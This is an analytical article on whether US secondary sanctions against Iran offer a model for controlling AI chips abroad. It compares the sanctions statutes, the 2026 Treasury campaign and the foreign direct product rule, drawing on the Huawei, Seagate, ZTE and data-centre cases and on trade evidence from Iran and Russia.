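# US secondary sanctions as a model for controlling AI chips abroad

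## How secondary sanctions reach firms outside the United States

Secondary sanctions are penalties that the United States threatens to impose on foreign firms for doing business with a country or person it has targeted, even if the business involves no American party, American goods or dollars. The United States has used them most fully against Iran. Since 2020 it has also used a different body of law to gain comparable reach over advanced computer chips, including those that train and run AI models. Whether it can govern AI chips worldwide as it has tried to govern trade with Iran depends in part on how well the Iran sanctions work, and on why they work where they do.

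The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers sanctions. Its main instrument is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. US persons must freeze the assets of anyone on the list and may not deal with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. OFAC's leverage comes from the dollar, and BIS's comes from the American software and machinery that foreign chipmakers depend on.

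In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks of payments, data and production grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining the node that everybody else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it and shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the power to exclude the "chokepoint effect". To use that power, the state also needs laws and regulators able to exploit its position.

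US banks are the hub for dollar payments. A bank in Istanbul that wants to pay a supplier in Seoul in dollars usually does so through a correspondent account, an account it holds at a US bank. If it loses that account, its customers who trade in dollars have to find another bank.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to US persons and to transactions that involve the United States, including dollar payments cleared there. A third-country firm (one from neither the United States nor the sanctioned country) can therefore violate them without having a US office, if its payment goes through New York.

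Secondary sanctions do not require a link to the United States. They apply to certain dealings with Iran "even where no U.S. nexus exists", according to Steptoe's *Treasury launches new broad Iran sanctions initiative and expands secondary sanctions risk*. If a Turkish bank serves an Iranian customer in lira, Washington can make it choose between that customer and its US correspondent account without claiming that the bank has committed an offence.

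People often confuse primary and secondary sanctions, in large part because of the BNP Paribas case. In June 2014 the French bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay about $8.97 billion, a record for a sanctions case. For years it had moved dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Most of the money was Sudanese. Its staff had left the clients' names out of payment messages so that US banks would not stop the transfers. The payments behind the plea went through the US financial system, through either BNP's New York branch or other American banks, which gave prosecutors their case. It was entirely a primary sanctions case. The sanctions parts of the other big settlements of the period, with HSBC, Standard Chartered and Commerzbank, were also primary sanctions cases.

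The BNP fine shows how expensive it is to break US law inside the United States, but it is not proof of what secondary sanctions can do. A bank that had paid the same clients in euros, through Frankfurt, would not have committed that offence. Congress wrote the secondary sanctions on Iran to close that route.

### The Iran statutes

The central mechanism dates from July 2010, when President Obama signed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA). Section 104 works in this order:

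1. A foreign bank knowingly handles a significant transaction for a listed Iranian party, such as the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps or an Iranian bank that Washington has blocked over weapons proliferation or terrorism. "Knowingly" covers what the bank should have known. "Significant" has no dollar threshold. Treasury's regulations list factors instead, among them the size and frequency of the transactions, how much management knew and whether the bank tried to hide them.
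2. The Treasury makes a finding against the bank. It does not need a court for this. In practice officials have usually visited the bank first and given it a chance to stop.
3. The Treasury orders US banks to close the foreign bank's correspondent accounts, or to keep them open only under strict conditions.

In the last step, the United States gives the order to American banks, over which it clearly has authority. The foreign bank bears the loss even though it receives no order itself.

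A foreign bank that screens its customers against OFAC's SDN list can see in advance which ones could expose it to secondary sanctions, because OFAC marks their entries. When OFAC listed Reza Mohammad Taeedi in August 2026, his entry in its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) included the words "Subject to Secondary Sanctions". Taeedi manages the Dubai branch of Iran's Bank Melli, according to Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

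CISADA did little to restrict Iran's oil sales. Section 1245 of the defence authorisation act for 2012, which Obama signed on 31 December 2011, targeted them by threatening to penalise foreign banks that dealt with the Central Bank of Iran, where buyers sent their oil payments. But the buyers included Japan, South Korea, India and much of southern Europe, and a sudden loss of Iranian crude could raise the price for everyone. Congress therefore limited the penalties in two ways. They applied to oil payments only if the president periodically determined that other producers could supply enough oil. Banks were also exempt for 180 days if their country had "significantly reduced" its purchases from Iran, after which the country had to qualify again.

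The State Department granted the exception to Japan and ten EU countries in March 2012 and to India, South Korea, Turkey and others in June. China, the largest buyer, received it on 28 June, the day the oil penalties took effect, so it was required to buy somewhat less every six months rather than stop buying. A further statute that August tightened the terms by requiring that, from early 2013, payments stay in an account in the buyer's own country, where Iran could spend them largely on that country's goods.

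Earlier penalties mostly applied to dealings with particular Iranian parties. The Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act of 2012 (IFCA), which became law in January 2013, extended them to whole sectors, including energy, shipping and shipbuilding, as well as to port operators, insurance and the trade in certain metals. A foreign company that supplied an Iranian shipyard now risked penalties even if the yard was not on a sanctions list. IFCA also reached well beyond banks. A manufacturer or shipping line has no correspondent account to lose, but Washington can put it on the SDN list, which gives its own banks reason to drop it.

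In January 2020, President Trump made the list of Iranian economic sectors subject to sanctions open-ended. Executive Order 13902 lets the Treasury secretary add a sector after consulting the secretary of state, and then sanction anyone who operates in it, according to Iran Watch's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026).

Presidents have also suspended and restored secondary sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions in January 2016 and kept most of the primary ones. A European bank could then finance a factory in Iran, but it could not send dollar payments through New York. Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed the secondary sanctions in two stages, that August and November. Eight oil buyers, including China, again received temporary exceptions, which ended in May 2019.

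### Bank of Kunlun, and targets too large to cut off

The Treasury has used section 104 against very few banks. One was Bank of Kunlun, a lender in Xinjiang, western China, controlled by the state oil company China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), which the Treasury sanctioned on 31 July 2012. According to the Treasury, Kunlun had handled hundreds of millions of dollars for at least six blocked Iranian banks by holding accounts, making transfers and paying letters of credit. US banks had ten days to close any correspondent account they held for Kunlun.

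Kunlun went on serving Iran after it lost access to the US banking system. It had little business in the United States, and its Iranian work was mostly settling oil and goods trade between China and Iran, which could pay each other in yuan or euros. Because it had nothing more to lose in the United States, it was a convenient bank for business that other Chinese banks wanted to avoid. The oil payments could continue without putting the larger banks' dollar accounts at risk.

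The insulation was only partial. In October 2018, shortly before the banking sanctions returned, Reuters reported that Kunlun had told clients it would stop accepting Iranian payments. A plausible reason is that its parent company, CNPC, has business and financing all over the world. Washington could have targeted CNPC or put Kunlun itself on the SDN list, neither of which it had done in 2012.

At the other end of the scale, cutting off some firms would hurt the United States and its allies too much. For example, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets, owes dollars to banks everywhere and is owed dollars by them. OFAC faced this problem in another sanctions programme in April 2018, when it listed the Russian aluminium producer Rusal because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska. The price of aluminium rose by about 30 per cent within two weeks, and European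 manufacturers protested. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with Rusal, and delisted it in January 2019 after Deripaska had cut his stake.

Roughly, a firm gives up its Iranian business if p × A is greater than V, where A is what it would lose with its access to the United States, p is the probability it assigns to Washington carrying out the threat, and V is the value of the Iranian business. For Kunlun, A was close to zero. For ICBC, A is enormous, but p falls as a bank's dollar business grows, because excluding the bank would do more damage in the United States. The threat should work best on banks in between, which need dollars and which the rest of the world could do without.

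### The campaign of August 2026

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and began a naval blockade of Iranian ports in April (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). On 24 August, during the war, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced "Operation Economic Outcast", the most ambitious attempt to use secondary sanctions. The campaign is aimed more at the countries that still trade with Iran than at Iran itself.

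In the concrete part of its "Economic D-Day" campaign against Iran, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned new targets and used Executive Order 13902 to add five sectors: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* counts nearly 60 entities, individuals and vessels. *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging* (Basu, 2026) gives more than 60, and the nine names that the State Department added the same day may account for the difference.

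The other part was an ultimatum that gave every country a "defined timeline" to shut down the Iran-related activity Washington had identified, or the Treasury would act. Bessent declined to name the countries or the deadlines. He said that the administration preferred "quiet diplomacy" and that countries deserved a chance to change their behaviour. When reporters pressed him on the slow pace, he answered, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" A Treasury secretary is unlikely to state the upper limit much more plainly. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) noted that, as of the launch, Washington had threatened measures against Iran's trading partners but had not imposed them.

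There was reason to doubt the threat because the United States already had wide secondary sanctions on trade with Iran and had enforced them only in part, including under this administration, according to Axios' *Bessent unveils sanctions designed to cripple Iran* (2026). Bessent promised action against a major financial institution by the end of the first week. On 28 August, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which has its own powers over correspondent accounts, proposed a rule to revoke those of Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati branches of an Egyptian bank. The branches had processed suspected billions for Iran in two and a half years, according to U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*. Alex Zerden, a former Treasury official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the week's public actions "do not match the hype".

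Stronger measures followed. On 4 September, the date of the State Department release in Mr. Sanctions' *September 4, 2026* (2026), OFAC sanctioned Golden Global, a Turkish investment bank. The Treasury accused it of helping Iran bring oil revenue from China to Turkey and turn it into cash and gold, Boston 25 News reported. OFAC also sanctioned VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*. VTB had few dollar dealings left to lose, because OFAC had already put it on the SDN list in February 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. FinCEN then cut off MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange, from the U.S. financial system. The exchange had facilitated at least $16 billion in illicit finance, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global’s Access to the U.S. Financial System*.

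On 2 December, a hundred days into the campaign, Bessent said that it had halted Iran's oil trade and driven its currency to a record low. Shalal reported that the Treasury counted 1,700 sanctions targets since February 2025. The currency did hit a record low, but it is hard to credit the secondary sanctions with this because the US Navy had also been blockading Iran's ports since April. The blockade, which has no equivalent for chips, stops tankers whether or not their buyers' banks fear the Treasury, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

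China is the better test, since it takes roughly 90 per cent of Iran's exported oil. Washington had already sanctioned Chinese companies before August. On 24 April it sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's Dalian refinery, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet*. Hengli is an independent refiner, known as a "teapot", rather than a state oil major. The next week the Treasury warned banks that they risked secondary sanctions if they supported teapots that buy Iranian oil, and then sanctioned a Chinese oil terminal, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Sanctions Iranian Exchanges, China Terminal on Oil Purchases* (2026).

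The Chinese targets of the August campaign were smaller. The first batch included Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong company that the Treasury accused of buying laser optics and other sensitive goods for an Iranian military university. It also included Sweet Ocean's sister company in Shenzhen, and logistics firms and payment fronts linked to them. Kameng Trading, a Hong Kong company that Debevoise describes as an alleged money-laundering front, followed four days later. On 21 October, OFAC's *Iran-related Designations; Belarus and North Korea Designations Removals* (2026) added no Chinese targets, only shipping companies and a law firm with addresses in Panama, Greece, Singapore and the Emirates.

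The Treasury singled out Egyptian, Turkish and Russian banks in these actions, but not ICBC or the other big Chinese state banks. Diplomacy partly explains this, since Xi Jinping was due at the White House on 24 September and both governments wanted to preserve a trade truce. *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (Tang and Amiri, 2026) quotes Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as saying the launch had been "very careful" to avoid specifics about China that might disrupt the summit. Cutting off a bank as large as ICBC would be costly even without a summit. Asked in August whether China was a target, Bessent replied that "no one is above the reach of U.S. sanctions", and in December an official said, without giving details, that more measures were coming.

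## How the foreign direct product rule reaches chips made abroad

The US can impose secondary sanctions without jurisdiction over the foreign deal, but BIS claims jurisdiction over the chips themselves. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US export law because American software or machinery was used to produce it. A person of any nationality who then supplies the chip to a forbidden buyer without a licence commits an offence.

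The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. An item "subject to the EAR" is under US jurisdiction wherever it is. These items include everything in the United States and everything of US origin. A foreign-made item is also included if its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent if it is going to a country such as Iran. The FDPR extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made items that may have no American parts.

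Whether the sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

### The three tests

BIS now has nine versions of the rule, by the count of *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law. They are built from three tests:

1. Input: what US technology or equipment went into making the item? It can be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. It can also come from a foreign plant that is itself such a product, or that has a "major component" that is, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.
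2. Output: what came out? Most versions cover only products in certain categories of the US control list.
3. Destination: where is the item going, or to whom? A version may name countries, companies or both.

Almost all advanced chips meet the input test, because leading factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. The reach of each version of the rule therefore depends mostly on the other two tests.

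### From military goods to Huawei

The United States adopted the foreign direct product rule in 1959, and for sixty years it applied to military items and satellites without much controversy. The long-standing "national security" version still covers only products that are themselves on the control list for national security reasons, are made with controlled US technology, and are bound for particular countries.

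In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply specified items without a licence. Foreign factories could still sell chips to Huawei if the chips were not subject to the EAR. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that Huawei had designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. In August it dropped the requirement that Huawei had designed the chips, so any product that passed the input test needed a licence if Huawei was a party to the sale.

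This version of the rule no longer depends on what the product is. *Out of Control* points out that it can reach a games console or an old laptop if the recipient is marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List. More than 150 Huawei affiliates are now on the list.

### Seagate's disk drives

Seagate, a disk-drive maker run from California and incorporated in Ireland, kept supplying Huawei after August 2020. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that its competitors had stopped and that Seagate became Huawei's "Key Strategic Supplier". BIS alleged that Seagate had exported or transferred foreign-made drives to Huawei without a licence, or caused others to do so, on 429 occasions. JD Supra's *BIS Imposes Historic Settlement* reports a total of about 7.4 million drives.

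The drives met the destination test because Huawei was on the list with the footnote. This version of the rule has no output test, so it did not matter that the drives were ordinary commercial goods that US law did not otherwise restrict. The case therefore depended on the input test. *Out of Control*, relying on an analysis by Larry Sussman of the data firm WireScreen, finds that the drives met this test because of machines in Singapore that coated the surfaces of the disks. The machines were direct products of controlled US technology. They had gone to Singapore lawfully, but they counted as a major component of the plant because they were essential to production, and this brought the drives under US law.

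Seagate had read the rule as applying only to the last stage of manufacturing, but BIS applied it to every stage. In April 2023 Seagate admitted the conduct and accepted a $300 million penalty, the largest BIS had ever imposed on its own (Thompson Hine, *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei*, 2023). BIS said the penalty was more than twice the profit on the sales, and let Seagate pay it over five years at $15 million a quarter.

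Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine* (2023) describes the case as one of the first major enforcement actions under the rule. The case shows how little American involvement the input test requires. It is weaker evidence that BIS can punish a manufacturer with no US presence, because BIS could easily act against Seagate's management and much of its business.

### Advanced chips, from 2022 to 2026

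The Huawei version restricts a buyer, whatever the product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes how, on 7 October 2022, the agency also began restricting advanced computing chips and computers containing them. A new FDPR applied the controls to such chips made abroad if they were going to China. BIS also gave 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List a "footnote 4", which works much like Huawei's footnote.

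These rules classify chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The most restricted category starts at 4,800. In 2022 the control covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links for China. The October 2023 rule removed the link-speed condition.

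The same rule also covers Chinese companies that buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. This applies even if the subsidiary is in, say, Malaysia. BIS repeated the requirement on 31 May 2026 because companies were unsure whether it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS (2026) added in the guidance that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

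In December 2024 BIS turned to the equipment that China needs to make its own chips. It created two more FDPRs aimed at production of the most advanced chips (Faegre Drinker, 2024). One applies to chipmaking equipment bound for certain countries, and the other to such equipment for organisations with a new "footnote 5" on the Entity List. At the same time, BIS added 140 entities to the list and imposed new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

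The destination test for advanced chips was the last to be removed. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and extended the advanced-chip FDPR to every destination. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, but it kept the FDPR's worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development.

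An H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan passes the input test because TSMC's factory uses American tools, and the output test because of its TPP. Under the 2023 version, its sale to a Norwegian company could have fallen outside the rule. Now the chip is subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States. The Norwegian company may need no licence to buy it, but BIS keeps jurisdiction over what happens to the chip afterwards.

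### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy H100s can rent them through the cloud. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign data centre could therefore lawfully give a Chinese customer remote use of chips that nobody could ship to that customer without a licence. In January 2026 BIS began to address this through licence conditions, including a requirement that applicants list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or seven other places (Federal Register, 2026).

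The rule of 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR, which restricts the supply of chips rather than the cloud service. Exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips now requires a licence if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

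Under the EAR, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, so it cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of Nvidia's later B200s at roughly 36,000 each. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. Those chips total about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. The rule therefore allows a good deal of commercial use, but a Chinese company would struggle to train a leading model on the computing power that one data centre can supply without a licence.

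An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing chips between buildings, because it also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rented 500 H100s to Chinese companies would together provide 15.8 million TPP and need a licence. If the sites were not linked, each would provide 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

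The control also covers changes of use. Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, then offers it 300 more that had been serving local customers. The total rises to about 12.6 million TPP. The operator would need a licence even though no chip has moved, because the EAR treats a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer. This applies whether or not the operator was a party to the original export.

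Data centres that were already above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is close to a secondary sanction because the stated consequence is losing access to future American technology. The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether similar earlier arrangements were lawful, so some operators may face liability for those arrangements.

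### What BIS has borrowed from sanctions

Until 2025, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was not restricted unless BIS listed it too. OFAC, by contrast, has long blocked unlisted companies if people or companies on the SDN list together own at least 50 per cent of them. BIS adopted the same test in the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. A company would face the Entity List's restrictions if listed companies owned at least half of it, singly or together, directly or through other companies.

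*Out of Control* estimates that the test affects tens of thousands of companies and criticises it as a poor guide to control. The test would cover a company half-owned by fifty listed shareholders with 1 per cent each, even if none of them had any say in running it, but not a company in which one listed shareholder held 49 per cent and thousands of small investors held the rest. A bank or chip distributor can at least check a fixed percentage without judging who really runs a company.

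The rule expanding end-user controls to affiliates is currently suspended. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after China agreed to hold back restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. The US government has used the rule as leverage in negotiations, much as it has suspended and restored sanctions on Iran.

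BIS's guidance of May 2025 on Huawei's Ascend AI chips covered the use of a Chinese product as well as the supply of American technology. BIS reasoned that Huawei's suppliers had probably made the chips with US technology and without the required licence. Under a general provision of the EAR, nobody may buy, sell, finance or use an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A cloud company in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips could therefore break US law without dealing with any American. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then removed those words and warned that using them risked a violation. The legal argument did not change, and a buyer who had read the guidance would find it hard to claim they did not know about the probable violation.

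Treasury also had a direct part in the November 2026 rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual description for a Commerce Department regulation. Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. Bessent had given Iran's trading partners a similar ultimatum three months earlier.

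### What a foreign firm can lose

For each violation, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. The Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations, for which individuals face up to 20 years in prison. For a foreign firm with few US assets, the larger danger is usually losing its supplies. If BIS puts the firm on the Entity List, its suppliers need licences that BIS may be inclined to refuse. A denial order is harsher, because it bars a company from taking part in transactions in anything subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with such items. Seagate received a five-year denial order, suspended as long as it complied with its settlement.

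ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shipped American equipment to Iran for years and hid the trade from investigators. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, divided among the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC. The deal included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended. BIS activated the order in April 2018 because ZTE had falsely told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved. The order cut ZTE off from American components it depended on, including Qualcomm's chips, and on 9 May the company announced that its main operations had ceased.

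The order against ZTE was an ordinary export control and did not need the FDPR. Even so, ZTE's offence was trading with Iran, and the loss of parts halted its operations in less than a month. In the earlier formula, A was nearly ZTE's whole business, whereas Bank of Kunlun had little to lose.

President Trump said he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. In June the company agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept outside compliance monitors for ten years, and BIS lifted the ban in July. The ban was a severe penalty, but it put so much at stake for China that the two presidents became involved.

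A chip-industry equivalent of Kunlun is possible. *Out of Control* gives the example of a manufacturer that has already built its factory with US technology, wants no more of it and owns no property within US reach. Such a company would have little to fear from a denial order. Advanced chipmakers fit this description poorly, however, because their machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the equipment suppliers' engineers for as long as they run.

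The two tools differ in law as follows.

| | Secondary sanctions | Foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A threat to exclude a foreign firm that does certain business | A prohibition on supplying certain items without a licence |
| US connection required | None | US technology, software or equipment used in production |
| What is cut off | Correspondent accounts, or all dealings with US persons if OFAC lists the firm | Chips and equipment for the restricted buyer; US-controlled goods for a violator under a denial order |
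| Who must check | Mainly banks, which screen customers against the SDN list; also traders, insurers and shippers | Manufacturers, distributors and data centres, which check the item, the buyer's ownership and the use |
| How a firm gets relief | It stops the business and asks the Treasury to lift the measure, or relies on an exception for its country | It applies for a licence before supplying the item, asks BIS to remove it from the Entity List, or settles |

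## How firms respond: compliance, withdrawal and evasion

Large Western companies left Iran in 2018 before Washington had penalised any of them for staying. The French oil company Total is the clearest case. In 2017 it signed a contract worth nearly $5 billion to develop part of South Pars, the Iranian side of the world's largest gas field. On 16 May 2018, eight days after Trump left the nuclear agreement, Total said it would withdraw unless the United States gave it a waiver. US banks took part in more than 90 per cent of Total's financing, and the company had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total received no waiver and had left by August. Its partner CNPC, the parent of Bank of Kunlun, took over its share but left in 2019.

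Some firms also gave up business that the law allowed, which is known as over-compliance. US sanctions exempt medical goods, but the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped supplying Iran with dressings for epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear. A bank earns little from handling a payment for such goods and still has to check the buyer, the buyer's bank and the carrier, so refusing is often cheaper.

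The lawful trade Iran lost to over-compliance is hard to measure, because its economy was also shrinking and short of foreign currency. There is a better estimate for Russia. *Risk of Sanctions*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, finds that trade fell after February 2022 even in many goods that were never sanctioned but that traders could have expected to be sanctioned later. That is close to over-compliance, although these traders may have feared a future ban more than a penalty for lawful sales.

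### Iran's oil, before and during the blockade

| Period | Iranian oil exports, barrels a day (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.2 to 2.5 million |
| 2013 | 1.1 million |
| Early 2018, with sanctions suspended | 2.5 million |
| Low point of 2019–20 | Under 500,000 |
| Early 2026, before the blockade | 2 million |
| September and October 2026 | None loaded onto tankers; 200,000 to 300,000 through Iraq |

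Secondary sanctions only partly explain the fall in Iran's oil exports between 2011 and 2013, since the EU also banned Iranian oil in July 2012 and stopped European insurers from covering the tankers. The fall after 2018 is better evidence of their effect because the EU opposed the sanctions that time. Exports still dropped by at least 80 per cent, though the pandemic also cut demand for oil in 2020.

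Exports then recovered while the sanctions stayed in place. The threat of sanctions had driven out the companies with the most to lose, but within a few years smaller ones had taken over the trade. These were mostly China's teapot refineries, which had little business in the United States and could buy the oil at a discount. By early 2026 Iran was exporting about two million barrels a day, mainly to China, according to *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (Brooks, 2026).

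The US blockade caused the collapse in Iran's oil exports in 2026. Hilotin reports in *Iran oil exports collapse* that exports were down 89 per cent by early June, less than two months after the blockade began. A deal that month briefly reopened the Strait of Hormuz, but the United States reimposed the blockade on 13 July. On 21 August, three days before the Treasury launched its sanctions campaign, Liu and Chen reported in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (2026) that sellers were already offering Chinese refiners fewer cargoes. Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026).

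The war alone probably did not cause the fall in Iran's oil sales. Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November as Ship Attacks Stay* (2026) reports that oil exports from the Gulf were above 80 per cent of their pre-war level in November, despite near-record attacks on ships. The comparison is rough, because air strikes had damaged Iran's energy sites and some of its neighbours can send oil around the strait by pipeline. Still, it leaves little of the fall for the August sanctions to explain. The sanctions' effect on oil sales will be visible only if they outlast the blockade.

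### Huawei after TSMC

In May 2020, BIS extended the FDPR to chips that Huawei designed. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month and made its last deliveries to the company in mid-September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC needed American machines.

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion, and its consumer business, mostly phones, shrank by half. Part of the drop came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough chips for it. By 2024 revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, helped by chips made in China. Iran could replace a refinery that stopped buying its oil with another refinery, but the only other possible supplier of Huawei's most advanced chips was Samsung, which also needed American tools.

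Some of TSMC's chips reached Huawei despite TSMC's compliance. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. TSMC had been making matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and it cut Sophgo off. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The analyst Gregory Allen estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and that April the press reported that TSMC itself could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If Sophgo was acting for Huawei, a single customer was enough to get around TSMC's refusal to supply Huawei, the best-known refusal under the FDPR.

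### Russia, where the United States used both tools

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS extended the FDPR to goods bound for Russia and for its military. The EU, Japan, Britain and others banned similar exports. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions if they served Russia's military industry. The order also covers indirect help, such as facilitating a customer's dealings, according to Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024).

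Both measures covered the goods Russia most needed for weapons. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain keep a list of 50 such "high-priority" product categories, including chips.

*High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) studied the first measure using monthly exports to Russia of 772 kinds of machinery and electronics from 2018 to 2023. The data covered exports from 26 countries that had imposed sanctions and 14 that had not, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, but left out most of the Middle East. The paper compared changes in exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned products to separate the effect of sanctions from the general slump in trade with Russia.

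Exports of high-priority goods from the sanctioning countries fell by about 98 per cent more than exports of unsanctioned products, while those from the other 14 countries rose by about 110 per cent more. The replacement took time, as exports from the 14 countries also dropped at first and regained their pre-war level by the end of 2022. Across all sanctioned technology goods, average monthly sales from the 26 sanctioning countries fell from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023, and sales from the 14 countries rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion, which left the total 27 per cent lower.

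The fall is much better established than the rise. When Korhonen and Simola repeated the analysis with a Poisson method, which handles months without trade better and gives large flows more weight, the fall remained but the rise in high-priority goods from the 14 countries disappeared. Those exports had also been growing unusually fast in the year before the invasion, perhaps because Russia was stocking up or trade was recovering from the pandemic. The estimate barely changed when Korhonen and Simola left out 2020 and 2021.

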